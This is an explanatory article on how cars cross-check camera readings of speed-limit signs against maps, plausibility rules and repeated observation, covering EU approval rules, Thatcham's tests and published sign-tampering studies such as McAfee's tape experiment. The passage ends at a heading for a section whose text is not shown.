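# Cross-checking traffic sign readings in cars: map data, plausibility rules, repeated observation and broadcast limits

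## How a car decides what the speed limit is

Traffic sign recognition lets a car read road signs with a camera, usually one behind the windshield. Software finds a sign in the camera image, identifies it, and passes the result to the instrument panel, a warning chime or the cruise control. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of the technology in at least thirteen of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States. In the European Union, every new car must have Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or limits the car's speed.

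The camera reading, which is the speed limit that the software takes from the image, can be wrong. Rain, glare or a truck may spoil the view, and people can tamper with signs. Manufacturers therefore add cross-checks, which compare the camera reading with a second source or a fixed rule before the car relies on it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) defines the applicable speed limit as the legal maximum for a vehicle of that category on the road it is traveling, and the perceived speed limit as the value that the car's own system arrives at. Cross-checks are meant to keep the perceived limit equal to the applicable one.

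### McAfee's tape test of 2020

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the best-known misreading of a speed-limit sign, which researchers caused on purpose. The security company's researchers first designed stickers in the laboratory that made an image classifier (software that assigns a picture to a category) mistake one sign for another. They then found that the stickers also fooled the camera system, made by the Israeli supplier Mobileye, in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. The team removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. In the end, a single two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign was enough to make the Model X display a limit of 85.

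McAfee ran 125 trials on a Tesla Model X over four days, using various stickers on speed limit signs, according to figures The Register obtained for *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). In 43 of the trials the sticker was a single strip of tape, and the camera system misread the sign as 85 mph in 25 of those, or 58 percent. Each time it did, the cruise control used 85 as its target speed, though the driver still had to switch it on by double-tapping a lever. With cruise control on, the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph, and the driver braked at about 50. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

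Mobileye objected that the altered sign could also fool a human driver, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, also quoted the company's promise that autonomous vehicles would "not rely on sensing alone" but would use crowdsourced maps too. Yet Tesla had already told owners in an early Model S manual, *Speed Assist*, that the car compared detected signs "against GPS data", meaning a stored limit for the car's position. McAfee's write-up leaves open whether the test cars had a stored limit for the test site and, if they did, why the cars used 85 instead. The test therefore shows that a misread speed limit could reach the cruise control of these cars, but it provides little evidence of how well a working map comparison would have done.

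The cars in the test are now old. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not fool it, though McAfee described that testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, and its newer cars did not appear to read signs at all when McAfee published. Within months, Electrek reported that Tesla's 2020.36 software update made the company's own cameras detect speed-limit signs, to improve the accuracy of its speed-limit data on local roads. Mobileye has since written that its cameras alone can pass the EU's tests, but that safety-critical uses need "robust redundancy", which it supplies with a map built from what customers' cars observe. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that Tesla acknowledged McAfee's findings but said it would not fix the generation of hardware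 used in the 2016 cars.

### From the image to the perceived limit

Most cars process a speed-limit sign in the same stages, starting with the camera, which has little time to capture it. Wang and colleagues, who tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, started each run about 50 meters from the sign because none of the cars detected it from farther away. At 100 km/h, a car covers that distance in 1.8 seconds.

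The next step is detection, in which the software searches each image for regions that contain a sign. Current cars use neural networks for this, but simpler methods already worked fairly well in 2009. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition* describes one such system, which ran on a laptop and processed about 20 grayscale images per second. It correctly handled about 90 percent of American and European speed-limit signs, with less than one false sign in 150 minutes of driving. It missed about 10 percent of signs and found but misread about 1 percent.

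The software then classifies the sign, deciding which type it is and what value it shows. The tape caused an error at this stage, since the Tesla found the sign but misread the number. Such errors also happen without tampering. In the experiments in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), image classifiers frequently mistook a 20 sign for a 70. They also confused a school-crossing sign with a cycle-crossing sign, which matters much less because both mean the driver should watch out.

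The car now has a camera reading, and it can consult other sources before accepting it:

- Earlier video frames. A sign appears in many successive images, and the software can require the readings to agree, a property called temporal consistency.
- Legal and practical rules. A plausibility rule rejects a value that no law in the country allows, or one that is very unlikely on this type of road.
- A digital map. It holds a speed limit for each stretch of road, the map limit. To look up the right stretch the car needs its position, which it gets largely from satellite positioning (GNSS, the general name for GPS, Galileo and similar systems).
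- Radio messages. Roadside transmitters or online services can send a limit or a roadworks warning to the car as data, so that no camera has to read it.

If the sources disagree, the car uses a further procedure to choose between them, and the result is the perceived limit. The car may not show it at once. In the three cars that could read speed limits, Wang and colleagues saw the new value appear only when the car was halfway past the sign, where the new limit starts. Until then the software kept the sign in memory, even when the researchers showed it for about a second and then hid it for a minute.

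### Display, warning and control

European rules distinguish three functions that use the perceived limit. An information function displays it, a warning function alerts a driver who exceeds it, and a speed control function is designed to keep the car at or below it. The harm from a wrong value depends heavily on which function is using it.

A wrong speed limit on the display doesn't affect the car's motion, and a driver who has seen the real sign can ignore it. Such errors are frequent in some models. Hyde (2026), in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, reported a finding by the British research center Thatcham Research that the MG ZS displays the wrong limit one time in four. When a chime accompanies the wrong number, the main effect is to irritate the driver. However, van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025) warn in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for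 In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, a guideline for the map and traffic-data industry, that unnecessary alerts encourage drivers to switch the system off.

Cruise control can use the limit the car has determined to set its speed. In older Teslas, the driver had to pull a lever to adopt the limit, and pull it again to adopt any later change. Newer designs can leave that step out. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), which the European safety-rating program uses to score new cars, gives points for cruise control that takes its speed from the limit information "with or without driver confirmation". The car must adopt the new speed, or offer it to the driver, within five seconds of a change in the limit. According to *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, a current Tesla manual, the set speed changes automatically to the highway's limit, plus any offset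 the driver has chosen, when the car enters an on-ramp.

Systems that also steer leave the driver even less to do. In September 2026 a Belgian road-safety group found that Tesla's supervised self-driving system frequently exceeded speed limits (Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). The driver has to notice such an error and intervene, but can simply disregard a wrong limit if the car only displays it.

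### Explicit, implicit, conditional and temporary limits

Whether the camera or the map is the better source depends on the kind of limit. Both can supply an explicit limit, which is a number on a sign, such as a permanent 70 beside a country road. The camera is better when the authorities have recently changed the sign, and the map is better when another vehicle hides it. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) already proposed using the two sources this way for the early laptop system.

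An implicit limit is set by a sign that doesn't show the number that applies. A German town-entry sign, for example, shows the name of the town, and drivers have to know that it sets a limit of 50 km/h. Camera software must recognize the sign and apply the right country's law. A map can store 50 km/h for the streets beyond the sign, so maps usually handle implicit limits better than cameras. European rules also count a crossed-out number as implicit, because it ends one limit without giving the next.

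Conditional limits apply only in certain circumstances, for example 80 km/h when the road is wet. A camera may read the small plate under the sign, and a map may store the condition, but the car needs other evidence, such as a rain sensor reading, to determine whether the condition holds. Where the map contains a conditional limit, a Tesla displays it as a second number below the first and leaves the driver to judge whether it applies. Euro NCAP gives more points to cars that determine this themselves.

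Cameras are better than maps at detecting temporary limits, such as 55 mph through a construction zone, because the crew may have put up the signs long after the last map update. But cameras can miss these signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 signs in construction zones. The system made one false detection and never confused one speed with another, but it detected only 54 percent of the signs, mainly because of rain at night and heavy fog. It read all three electronic message boards that the camera captured clearly, but could not reliably read four others that were blurred or incomplete. A missed roadworks sign is hard to catch with a map that lacks the roadworks, because the car and the map both still have the old limit.

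### Accidents, attacks and the direction of the error

Most wrong readings occur without an attacker. The current edition of Tesla's *Speed Assist* lists causes such as fog, low sun, a dirty windshield, a vehicle close ahead, outdated map data and temporary signs in unusual formats. These errors arise independently of the cross-checks, whereas someone who tampers with a sign can choose the place and the value, and may know which checks the reading has to pass.

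One type of attack, called a hiding attack, makes a real sign go undetected. Wang and colleagues put printed patches from three earlier studies on stop signs and 25 mph signs. No patch hid a speed-limit sign, and only two of the 30 combinations of patch, sign and car worked, both hiding a stop sign from the same car. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph in bright sunshine, so the result covers a narrow range of conditions. Even so, it is much less alarming than the same attacks' average laboratory success rate of 52 percent.

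An appearing attack makes the car register a sign that is not there. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) used a drone to project an image of a traffic sign, which caused a Mobileye driver-assistance camera to issue a false notification. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used AI-generated sign images on production cars from leading brands. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing sign, with 97 percent success over ten runs per scenario. A run counted as a success if the sign appeared on the display, so the experiment does not show that any of the cars would have braked.

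McAfee's tape is an alteration attack, in which a real sign remains visible but the car misreads it. Such attacks can also make a system mistake one kind of sign for another. Beene recalls that in 2017 researchers used four stickers to make a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit.

Any of these errors, accidental or deliberate, can raise or lower the perceived limit. An error that raises it can lead to speeding, which is most dangerous where people walk. Van der Laan and colleagues cite a European Transport Safety Council estimate that a pedestrian is five times as likely to die in a collision at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. An error that lowers the limit can make a car slow down on a fast road for no reason that the driver behind can see. European rules limit this effect for the speed control function, which may not slow the car by more than 3 meters per second squared and must let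 the driver override it with the accelerator. Hiding a sign can cause either error, because the car may simply keep the previous limit. The perceived limit then stays too high if the hidden sign marks the start of a 25 mph zone, or too low if it marks the end of roadworks.

Cruise control can respond to a speed limit misread as too high but not to one misread as too low. In an older manual, Tesla told drivers that pulling the lever twice when the car was not already cruising at a set speed would set the cruising speed to the current speed or the speed limit, "whichever is greater". Under that rule, a car traveling at 35 mph would accelerate if it misread the sign as 85 but stay at 35 if it misread the sign as 15.

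## What European law requires of speed-limit recognition

EU law restricts how manufacturers can design these checks, despite the range of possible sources. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 makes intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory, and the Delegated Regulation of 2021 sets out what the system must do and which tests it must pass. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, the requirement applies to new types of car, van, bus and truck from 6 July 2022, and to every new vehicle in those classes from 7 July 2024. A type is a design that an authority approves after testing sample vehicles, which allows the manufacturer to sell all the vehicles it builds to that design.

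### What the car must do

Under the European Commission's rules, a car's intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system must determine the new limit within 2.0 seconds of the car passing a numerical speed-limit sign. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 56 meters in that time. This requirement applies day and night, provided the car has had an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second and there is no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The same deadline applies to signs that set an implicit limit.

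When the system cannot determine a limit because leaves hide the sign, someone has turned it, or several signs conflict, the car must show a dedicated signal. If it also displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number. Disagreement between the camera and the map is not among the listed reasons for this signal, so a car that reads 85 where its map holds 35 may display 85 without the signal or a question mark.

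The driver can override the speed control function with the accelerator or switch ISA off altogether, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. If cruise control is holding a speed above the perceived limit, the car must try to slow down or give a visible and audible warning. The regulation has no equivalent rule for cruise control that speeds up because the perceived limit is too high, as happened in McAfee's test.

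Manufacturers must keep the system as reliable as the approval test demands for at least 14 years after they build the vehicle. If it uses a map, they must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a "reasonable fee" after that. The owner's manual must explain that the system needs these updates to maintain its performance, but owners do not have to install them. When authorities check vehicles already on the market, they consider the latest available update, so their results can be better than those of a car whose owner has let the map go out of date.

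### How the approval tests work

One test checks whether the car recognizes explicit limits. The technical service, a laboratory that does the assessment for the authority, selects at least three different speed-limit signs, including an electronic one, and places them along a public road or a test track. The car drives past each sign faster than the number on it. To pass, it must display the right number for every sign within 2.0 seconds. If the manufacturer and the laboratory agree, they can replace the road or track test with an equivalent laboratory procedure.

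A longer drive on public roads in the EU measures reliability. The route is normally 400 km, though the laboratory may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways or similar roads must each make up at least a quarter of it, and at least 15 percent of the distance must be in darkness. The score is called the true positive distance, or TP_D:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

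Here d_total is the distance over which a road sign or the national default set the applicable limit, and d_correct is the part of that distance over which the perceived limit was right. To pass, the car must be right over at least 90 percent of the total distance and at least 80 percent of the distance on each of the three road types. It can therefore pass with errors over 40 km out of 400. If the route includes 100 km of urban roads, up to 20 km of the errors can occur there.

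The manufacturer, the laboratory and the authority agree on an outline of the route in advance. A system that relies on machine learning may have extra practice before the test, though not on any part of the route. But the rules do not ban correcting the map along the route. For the rest of the EU, the laboratory relies on documents in which the manufacturer identifies difficult situations in the member states and assesses how reliable the map data are.

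### Signs that the map does not know

For the explicit-sign test, the positions of the signs must not be in the car's map at the start. On a public road, the signs must also differ from the ones that normally stand there, so the limit stored in an accurate map will differ from the one on the sign. These rules are meant to ensure that cars recognize temporary signs at roadworks. A car that displays a camera reading only when the map agrees with it would therefore fail.

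An approved car has to accept the number on a new roadworks sign even when the map holds a different one. This matters for security because an altered sign can also give the camera a clear number that differs from the map, and the car cannot tell the two signs apart from the map alone.

The test still allows several checks. All the signs show limits from the regulation's catalogue of national signs, so a car can reject a number that no sign in the country shows. The software can compare video frames throughout the approach, as long as it decides in time. The rules also let a car meet the requirement with real-time information from other vehicles, which a manufacturer could use to confirm the camera's readings.

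The legal test covers only the displayed limit. A manufacturer could display the sign's number at once but require the map to agree, or the driver to confirm, before cruise control accelerates. Such a car could pass the test, and with a correct map it would not have accelerated toward 85 mph in McAfee's experiment. A low reading needs less checking, because the test was designed with roadworks in mind, and a car that ignored a new, lower limit there would endanger the crew.

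The regulation describes a combination of camera, satellite positioning and digital maps as "the preferred option with the greatest reliability", but it does not allow a system to reject every sign that is missing from the map.

### Damaged, altered and false signs

The performance requirements apply only to signs without significant damage that "materially affects" their visual properties, such as fading, bending or vandalism. They also exclude signs covered by snow, dirt or foliage. No approval test uses a sign altered to make the car misread it, so approval is not evidence that a car can withstand tampering.

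Whether McAfee's strip of tape would count as significant damage is debatable. If it did not, and a test car passed such a sign on the 400 km drive, the error would count against the car. But displaying 85 instead of 35 for 0.7 km would lower the score by less than 0.2 percentage points, the same amount as displaying 40 instead of 35 over the same distance.

Point 5 of the technical annex removes further signs from the calculation, including those that are partly hidden, missing, turned the wrong way or ambiguous. If the car detects a stationary sign that doesn't apply to the road but looks "very realistic or life-like", the laboratory may also agree to leave the error out. This makes sense for an accidental lookalike, because misreading one reveals little about the car's general reliability. But an attacker would also make realistic false signs, and the AI-generated images that fooled production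 cars in 2025 could qualify for the exclusion.

The excluded stretches count neither as correct nor as wrong, but the manufacturer can ask to include those where the system got the limit right. A cross-check that correctly supplies the limit when a sign is overgrown can therefore raise the score, while a car without one is not marked down for missing the sign.

Manufacturers have a general duty to design ISA to avoid or minimize errors "under real driving conditions", but the regulation sets no numerical limit on errors beyond the test thresholds. They must also give the laboratory a confidential outline of how they protect the system against simple unauthorized modification, unless there is a second way to check that it works. This requirement covers only the equipment in the car, not road signs.

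### Thatcham's test of three cars

A score based on distance gives little weight to places where the limit changes often. Thatcham Research examined this in a study published in June 2026. Its team drove three cars for more than three weeks and a little over 4,500 miles, according to Hyde. They calculated the share of the distance over which the display showed the correct limit, as in the EU test, but also checked whether it was right each time the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that they disregarded delays of up to two seconds.

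| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

An invented example shows how the two scores can be so far apart. Suppose the limit changes 200 times on a 400 km route, and the car misses 50 of the changes, displaying the wrong limit for 0.7 km each time. The display is then wrong for 35 km and right for the other 365 km, or 91.25 percent of the distance. But the car has handled only 150 of the 200 changes correctly, or 75 percent.

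If every error begins at a missed change, the two scores have a simple relationship:

share of distance wrong = share of changes missed × (average length of an error / average distance between changes)

In the example, changes are 2 km apart on average, so the result is 0.25 × (0.7 / 2) = 0.0875, or 8.75 percent. Applied to Thatcham's figures, the formula suggests that the MG's errors lasted about a third of the average distance between changes, and the BMW's about a sixth. A car that makes many mistakes can still score well on a distance-based measure if it corrects them quickly. For a driver who hears a false warning each time, the number of mistakes probably matters more.

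Neither score reflects how wrong the limit is. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Hyde that the Tesla was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The car with the best scores may therefore make the more dangerous mistakes. All three cars also displayed limits that are not legal in the UK (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph). In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026), Al-Ani recommends filtering out such values, but the EU rules do not require this filtering.

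The study covers only three cars, although Thatcham told Autocar that their systems are representative of 10 percent of those in new cars. The results do not show how close the MG came to failing EU approval, because the EU test is run on EU roads and excludes hidden and ambiguous signs. None of the three reports mentions whether Thatcham also excluded such signs. The gap between the two scores is stronger evidence, since both come from the same drives. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90 percent, scored by limit change, which only the BMW would have met.

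### Euro NCAP, IIHS and systems that steer

Euro NCAP already scores how accurately cars register limit changes. Its current protocol, from July 2026, requires a drive of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries and awards two points for accuracy by distance and two for accuracy by event. The distance score must exceed 80 percent. The event threshold is written as "> 80 -10%", which appears to allow a ten-point tolerance. An event can be a change in the real limit or in the displayed one, so a car also loses marks for displaying a limit that doesn't exist. However, at least 60 percent of the route in each country must be highway and only 5 to 10 percent urban roads, where errors are most worrying given van der Laan and colleagues' pedestrian figures.

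The distance score uses the total distance driven, with no exclusion for damaged signs. A vandalized sign on the route could therefore affect the result, but only by chance, because the protocol includes no deliberate tampering. Euro NCAP also rewards more current maps than the law requires. A car gets one point for updating its speed-limit data over the air at least quarterly and two for streaming it continuously.

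The same protocol gives eight points for cruise control that adopts the perceived limit, twice as many as for accuracy. If the new set speed is higher than the current speed, the car must start to accelerate when traffic allows. Misreading a limit as too high therefore matters more than under the EU rules, which only require the car to display a limit and discourage speeding. Euro NCAP also gives the points to systems that ask the driver to confirm the new speed, so manufacturers can keep that safeguard.

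In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests and rates cars for consumers. Its *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from June, describes trials on a closed track in daylight and good weather. In one, the car passes two signs at least 500 feet apart, the second with a lower limit, and the testers check what the car displays. In others, it passes a 25 or 45 mph sign at various speeds above the limit, and the testers check whether and how it warns the driver. The testers use standard signs and switch off adaptive cruise control, so the draft doesn't cover tampering or what cruise control does with a wrong limit. IIHS will decide how to score the results after a first round of tests.

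UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance covers systems that both steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. The current dispute about these systems in Europe is over how fast a car may go once it has identified the limit. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) calls on the EU to reject two speed-related functions of Tesla's supervised self-driving system. ETSC objects in particular to the offset, which lets the car exceed the limit by a margin. Euro NCAP, by contrast, accepts offsets of up to 10 km/h in its rating. EU member states may vote on approving the Tesla system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

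An offset adds to any error in the perceived limit. If a car reads a 50 km/h sign as 80 and the driver has chosen an offset of 10 km/h, its target speed will be 90 km/h. Even with a perfect cross-check, the target would be 60 km/h, which is still above the legal limit.

### The position in Great Britain

Northern Ireland is the only part of the UK where ISA has been mandatory in new cars since 2024, although Awan and Autocar both write that it has been mandatory across the UK. The Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) explains that the EU requirement does not apply in Great Britain because it took effect after the UK left the EU. Northern Ireland follows it under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. Many cars in Great Britain have ISA anyway, including the three that Thatcham tested.

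In July 2026 the Department for Transport announced that it would make 18 safety technologies, including ISA, compulsory for mass-produced vehicles. It had proposed using the EU's delegated regulation as the technical standard for ISA. New vehicle types will have to comply 12 months after the legislation takes effect, and all newly registered vehicles later, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026). If the final legislation keeps the EU test unchanged, British approval will use the distance-based score that Thatcham criticizes.

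### Drivers who switch the system off

Thatcham argues that wrong limits lead drivers to switch ISA off. Surveys confirm that many drivers do switch it off, but the reason is less clear. The consumer organization Which? asked more than 1,500 drivers about five assistance features, and speed assistance was the one they most often disabled. Nearly half of its users disabled it at least occasionally because they saw no need for it, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*. Better accuracy might not persuade these drivers, but Which? also found that one bad experience can be enough to destroy a driver's trust in such features.

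Truck drivers behave similarly. In a German survey of more than 500 of them, 59 percent did not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five often switched them off. ISA was the second most commonly disabled system, after lane keeping, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026).

Data from the vehicles would be better evidence than drivers' recollections. The European Commission's regulation requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance ISA is on, how often drivers override the perceived limit, and how long they wait before switching the system off. Authorities had to pass combined figures to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the following two years. But manufacturers don't have to report whether the perceived limit was correct, so an override might mean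 that the driver was speeding, or that the driver had read the sign and the car had got it wrong.

*Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the main regulation, requires the Commission to evaluate the accuracy and error rate of ISA in real driving and to propose new legislation where appropriate. ETSC (2026) notes in its response to the Commission's mid-point road-safety report that the Commission has committed to evaluating the regulation in 2027. Small electric cars could be slower to benefit from any improvement. ETSC (2026) explains in a briefing opposing the plan that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to freeze these cars' safety standards for ten years, although they would still need ISA.

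Future rules may also give the perceived limit more influence over the car. Caradisiac's *L'Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026) reports, without official confirmation, that the Commission is working on a law that by 2030 would make cars slow down automatically when they exceed the limit. If this becomes law, misreading a limit as too low would slow many cars that now only chime.

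## Rules that reject impossible or unlikely limits

Plausibility rules are the cheapest cross-checks because they need no second sensor. The simplest rule checks a reading against a list of the limits that exist in the country. Thatcham saw cars in Britain display limits that do not exist there, which suggests that some current cars lack even this check. More elaborate rules consider the type of road, the previous limit, or the sign's appearance and position. These catch more misreadings but also reject some genuine signs.

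### Permitted values and road classes

A permitted-values filter accepts only the numbers that speed-limit signs in the country can show. In the UK, the usual list is 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph, so the filter rejects a reading of 15 or 80. But it passes all 30 possible errors in which a car misreads one of these six limits as another.

The car also has to know which country it is in. The European Commission's regulation lets manufacturers either detect the country automatically or have the driver select it from a menu, and the car keeps a manual selection after a restart. A driver from Northern Ireland might cross into the Republic, where signs are in km/h, and forget to change the country. The filter would then reject the 80, 100 and 120 km/h signs, and the car could read a 50 km/h sign as 50 mph (80 km/h).

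A road-class rule keeps a separate list of possible limits for each type of road. On a British single carriageway, which has no central divider, the highest limit for cars is 60 mph, so the rule can reject a reading of 70. This removes five of the 25 ways to misread one of the lower limits as a different limit. Such rules are better at rejecting readings that are too high than readings that are too low, because roadworks can bring a very low limit to a motorway. The car usually takes the road class from a map, so it will apply the wrong list if it mistakenly places itself on the motorway instead of the street beside it.

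### Changes from the previous limit

A jump rule rejects a reading that differs too much from the limit in force before the sign. Its effect is easiest to calculate for repeaters, which only remind drivers of the current limit. A rule that allows changes of up to 20 mph accepts 18 of the 30 misreadings, ten that are off by 10 mph and eight that are off by 20. It rejects the other 12, including a 20 read as a 70, the kind of error that was frequent in the N-version voting experiments.

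The same threshold also applies to signs that start a new limit, unless the software can tell them from repeaters. A stricter rule therefore rejects more genuine changes:

| Largest allowed change | Misreadings passed at a repeater | Example of a genuine change rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 10 of 30 | 60 to 40 |
| 20 mph | 18 of 30 | 70 to 40 |
| 30 mph | 24 of 30 | 70 to 30 |
| 40 mph | 28 of 30 | 70 to 20 |

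A car that rejects a genuine drop from 70 to 40 keeps using 70, perhaps through roadworks. A manufacturer can avoid this by applying the rule only to increases. With a 20 mph threshold, this version accepts 24 of the 30 misreadings, because it accepts every reading that is too low. It still rejects a genuine rise from 30 to 60 at the edge of a village, but that error leaves the car too slow rather than too fast.

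When the limit changes, the rule can accept a misreading that is wrong by more than the threshold. If the limit falls from 50 to 30 mph and the camera reads 70, the rule accepts the reading because it is only 20 mph above the previous limit, although it is 40 mph too high.

The previous limit may be wrong. If a car has mistakenly accepted 20 mph on a 50 mph road, the rule will reject the correct signs that follow. The software can correct this by accepting a value once two successive signs have shown it, but the wrong limit then lasts until the second sign.

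### The 35 mph sign read as 85

A single nationwide list of permitted US speed limits would have accepted the 85 mph misreading in McAfee's tape test, because Texas has posted that limit since 2012 on a tolled section of State Highway 130 south of Austin. No other state had an 85 mph limit when McAfee ran its trials, so a separate list for each state would have rejected the reading everywhere outside Texas.

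The other numerical rules would have worked better. A road-class rule would have caught the error even in Texas, provided the car knew it was on an ordinary road and not that toll road. A jump rule with a 20 mph threshold would have rejected 85 unless the previous limit had been at least 65. The cars accepted 85, so their software either had no such rule or had one loose enough to accept it. These rules might not stop someone who made the 35 look like a 55, because 55 is a common American limit and only 20 mph higher.

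### Shape, color and symbols

A sign's appearance can also show that the classifier is wrong, as when software reports a stop sign, which is octagonal, on a round plate. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with 24 rules of this kind for 12 types of German sign. A neural network classifies the whole sign, while 18 smaller models each examine only its border or only the symbols inside. Half of the rules give a feature that a type of sign must have, for example that every stop sign is an octagon, and the other half identify the type from a feature, for example that every octagon is a stop sign.

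No single rule overrides the classifier. The system weighs all the evidence for each possible answer o:

P(o) ∝ exp(b_o + Σ w_k f_k(o))

Here f_k(o) is 1 if answer o is consistent with the output of model k and 0 otherwise, w_k is the weight the system has learned for that model, and b_o is a constant for each answer. Suppose the classifier, with a weight of 2, labels a sign covered in stickers as not a stop sign, while an octagon detector, with a weight of 3, indicates that it is one. If nothing else favors either answer, the probability of a stop sign is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73 percent.

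The classifier was so accurate on clean images that ordinary training would have given it nearly all the weight. The team therefore randomly flipped some of the classifier's outputs during training, which forced the system to use the other models too.

The test used 40 images of American stop signs with digitally added stickers from an earlier attack. The classifier alone recognized two of them, and the full system recognized 35. But a classifier retrained to cope with small patches recognized 36 without any rules and all 40 with them.

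Stop signs are also easy to check by shape, because no other sign in the set is an octagon. The 20, 50 and 120 km/h signs all have the same border, so the system has only a single digit-reading model to check the classifier against. McAfee's tape changed a number but not the sign's shape, so a border rule would not have caught it.

Gürel and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case, accuracy is at least

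1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where n is the number of supporting models for each of the two kinds of rule. The rate α is how often a model gives its signal when it should, and ε is how often it does so when it should not. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy is 51 percent for n = 1 and 97 percent for n = 5. The proof assumes that the models make their errors independently, which is doubtful on a real road, where glare or fog can spoil the border and the digits together. Speed-limit signs also gain little from a larger n if the extra models look at the border.

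The rules lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.38 to 98.28 percent, which means about 67 errors instead of 24 on the 3,888 test images. For a car that rarely encounters a tampered sign, the extra errors could outnumber the attacks that the rules prevent.

### Size, position and signs that are not real objects

An image can have the right number, shape and color without being a road sign. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page in its 2026 owner's manual, warns that the system may not work properly when a sign is attached to another vehicle.

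A car can check a sign's size by comparing two images with the distance driven between them. If the sign is s₁ pixels wide in one image and s₂ pixels wide after the car has driven d meters toward it, the remaining distance is

Z = d × s₁ / (s₂ − s₁)

and the real width is s₂ × Z / f, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose a sign grows from 20 to 25 pixels over 10 meters and f is 1,600. The sign is then 40 meters away and about 0.63 meters wide, which is plausible. A speed sticker on a truck traveling at the same speed as the car does not grow at all, so the formula gives no finite distance and the software can reject it. The same geometry gives the sign's height above the road.

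The European Commission's rules allow this check because they require cars to recognize only signs whose design, size and position meet national standards. But a strict height rule could reject a genuine roadworks sign on a low frame, and a rule against moving signs could reject one on a maintenance truck.

At least one commercial camera, the Mobileye unit in the drone experiment, accepted signs in very unlikely places. In *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues ran similar tests and also varied the color, shape and diameter of the projected signs and the surrounding light. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made Tesla's Autopilot stop a car in the middle of the road by showing a stop sign for 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement.

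Their proposed defense, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one property of a detected sign:

- Context: whether a sign belongs at that spot, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself cut out.
- Surface: whether the sign has a realistic texture, without bricks or leaves showing through.
- Light: whether the sign is unusually bright, as projections tend to be.
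- Depth: whether the sign and its background shift between video frames as solid objects would.

In GhostBusters, a fifth network combines the outputs of the other four. The team separated the tasks because a single network might rely mostly on brightness and fail when an attacker corrected the brightness. In tests, GhostBusters caught 99.4 percent of the false signs without rejecting a real one, compared with 97.6 percent for a single network. It took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a powerful graphics card, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

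The evidence on false rejections is weaker. The team collected images of real signs at night, projected false signs onto nine surfaces, and tested the system on held-out images from the same collections. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero false rejections would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,700, at 95 percent confidence. The team had also tuned the threshold to produce zero false rejections.

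GhostBusters would not have flagged the sign McAfee altered with tape, because it was a real object in its proper place. A well-made printed sign on a post would probably also pass most of the checks, since it doesn't glow or take on the texture of a wall.

Manufacturers may have good reason to be cautious about such rejections. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, with the car reacting to objects its camera detects even if its radar and ultrasonic sensors do not. Ignoring a real stop sign or pedestrian could be fatal, while wrongly rejecting a higher speed limit is much less dangerous.

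### Sign descriptions from vision-language models

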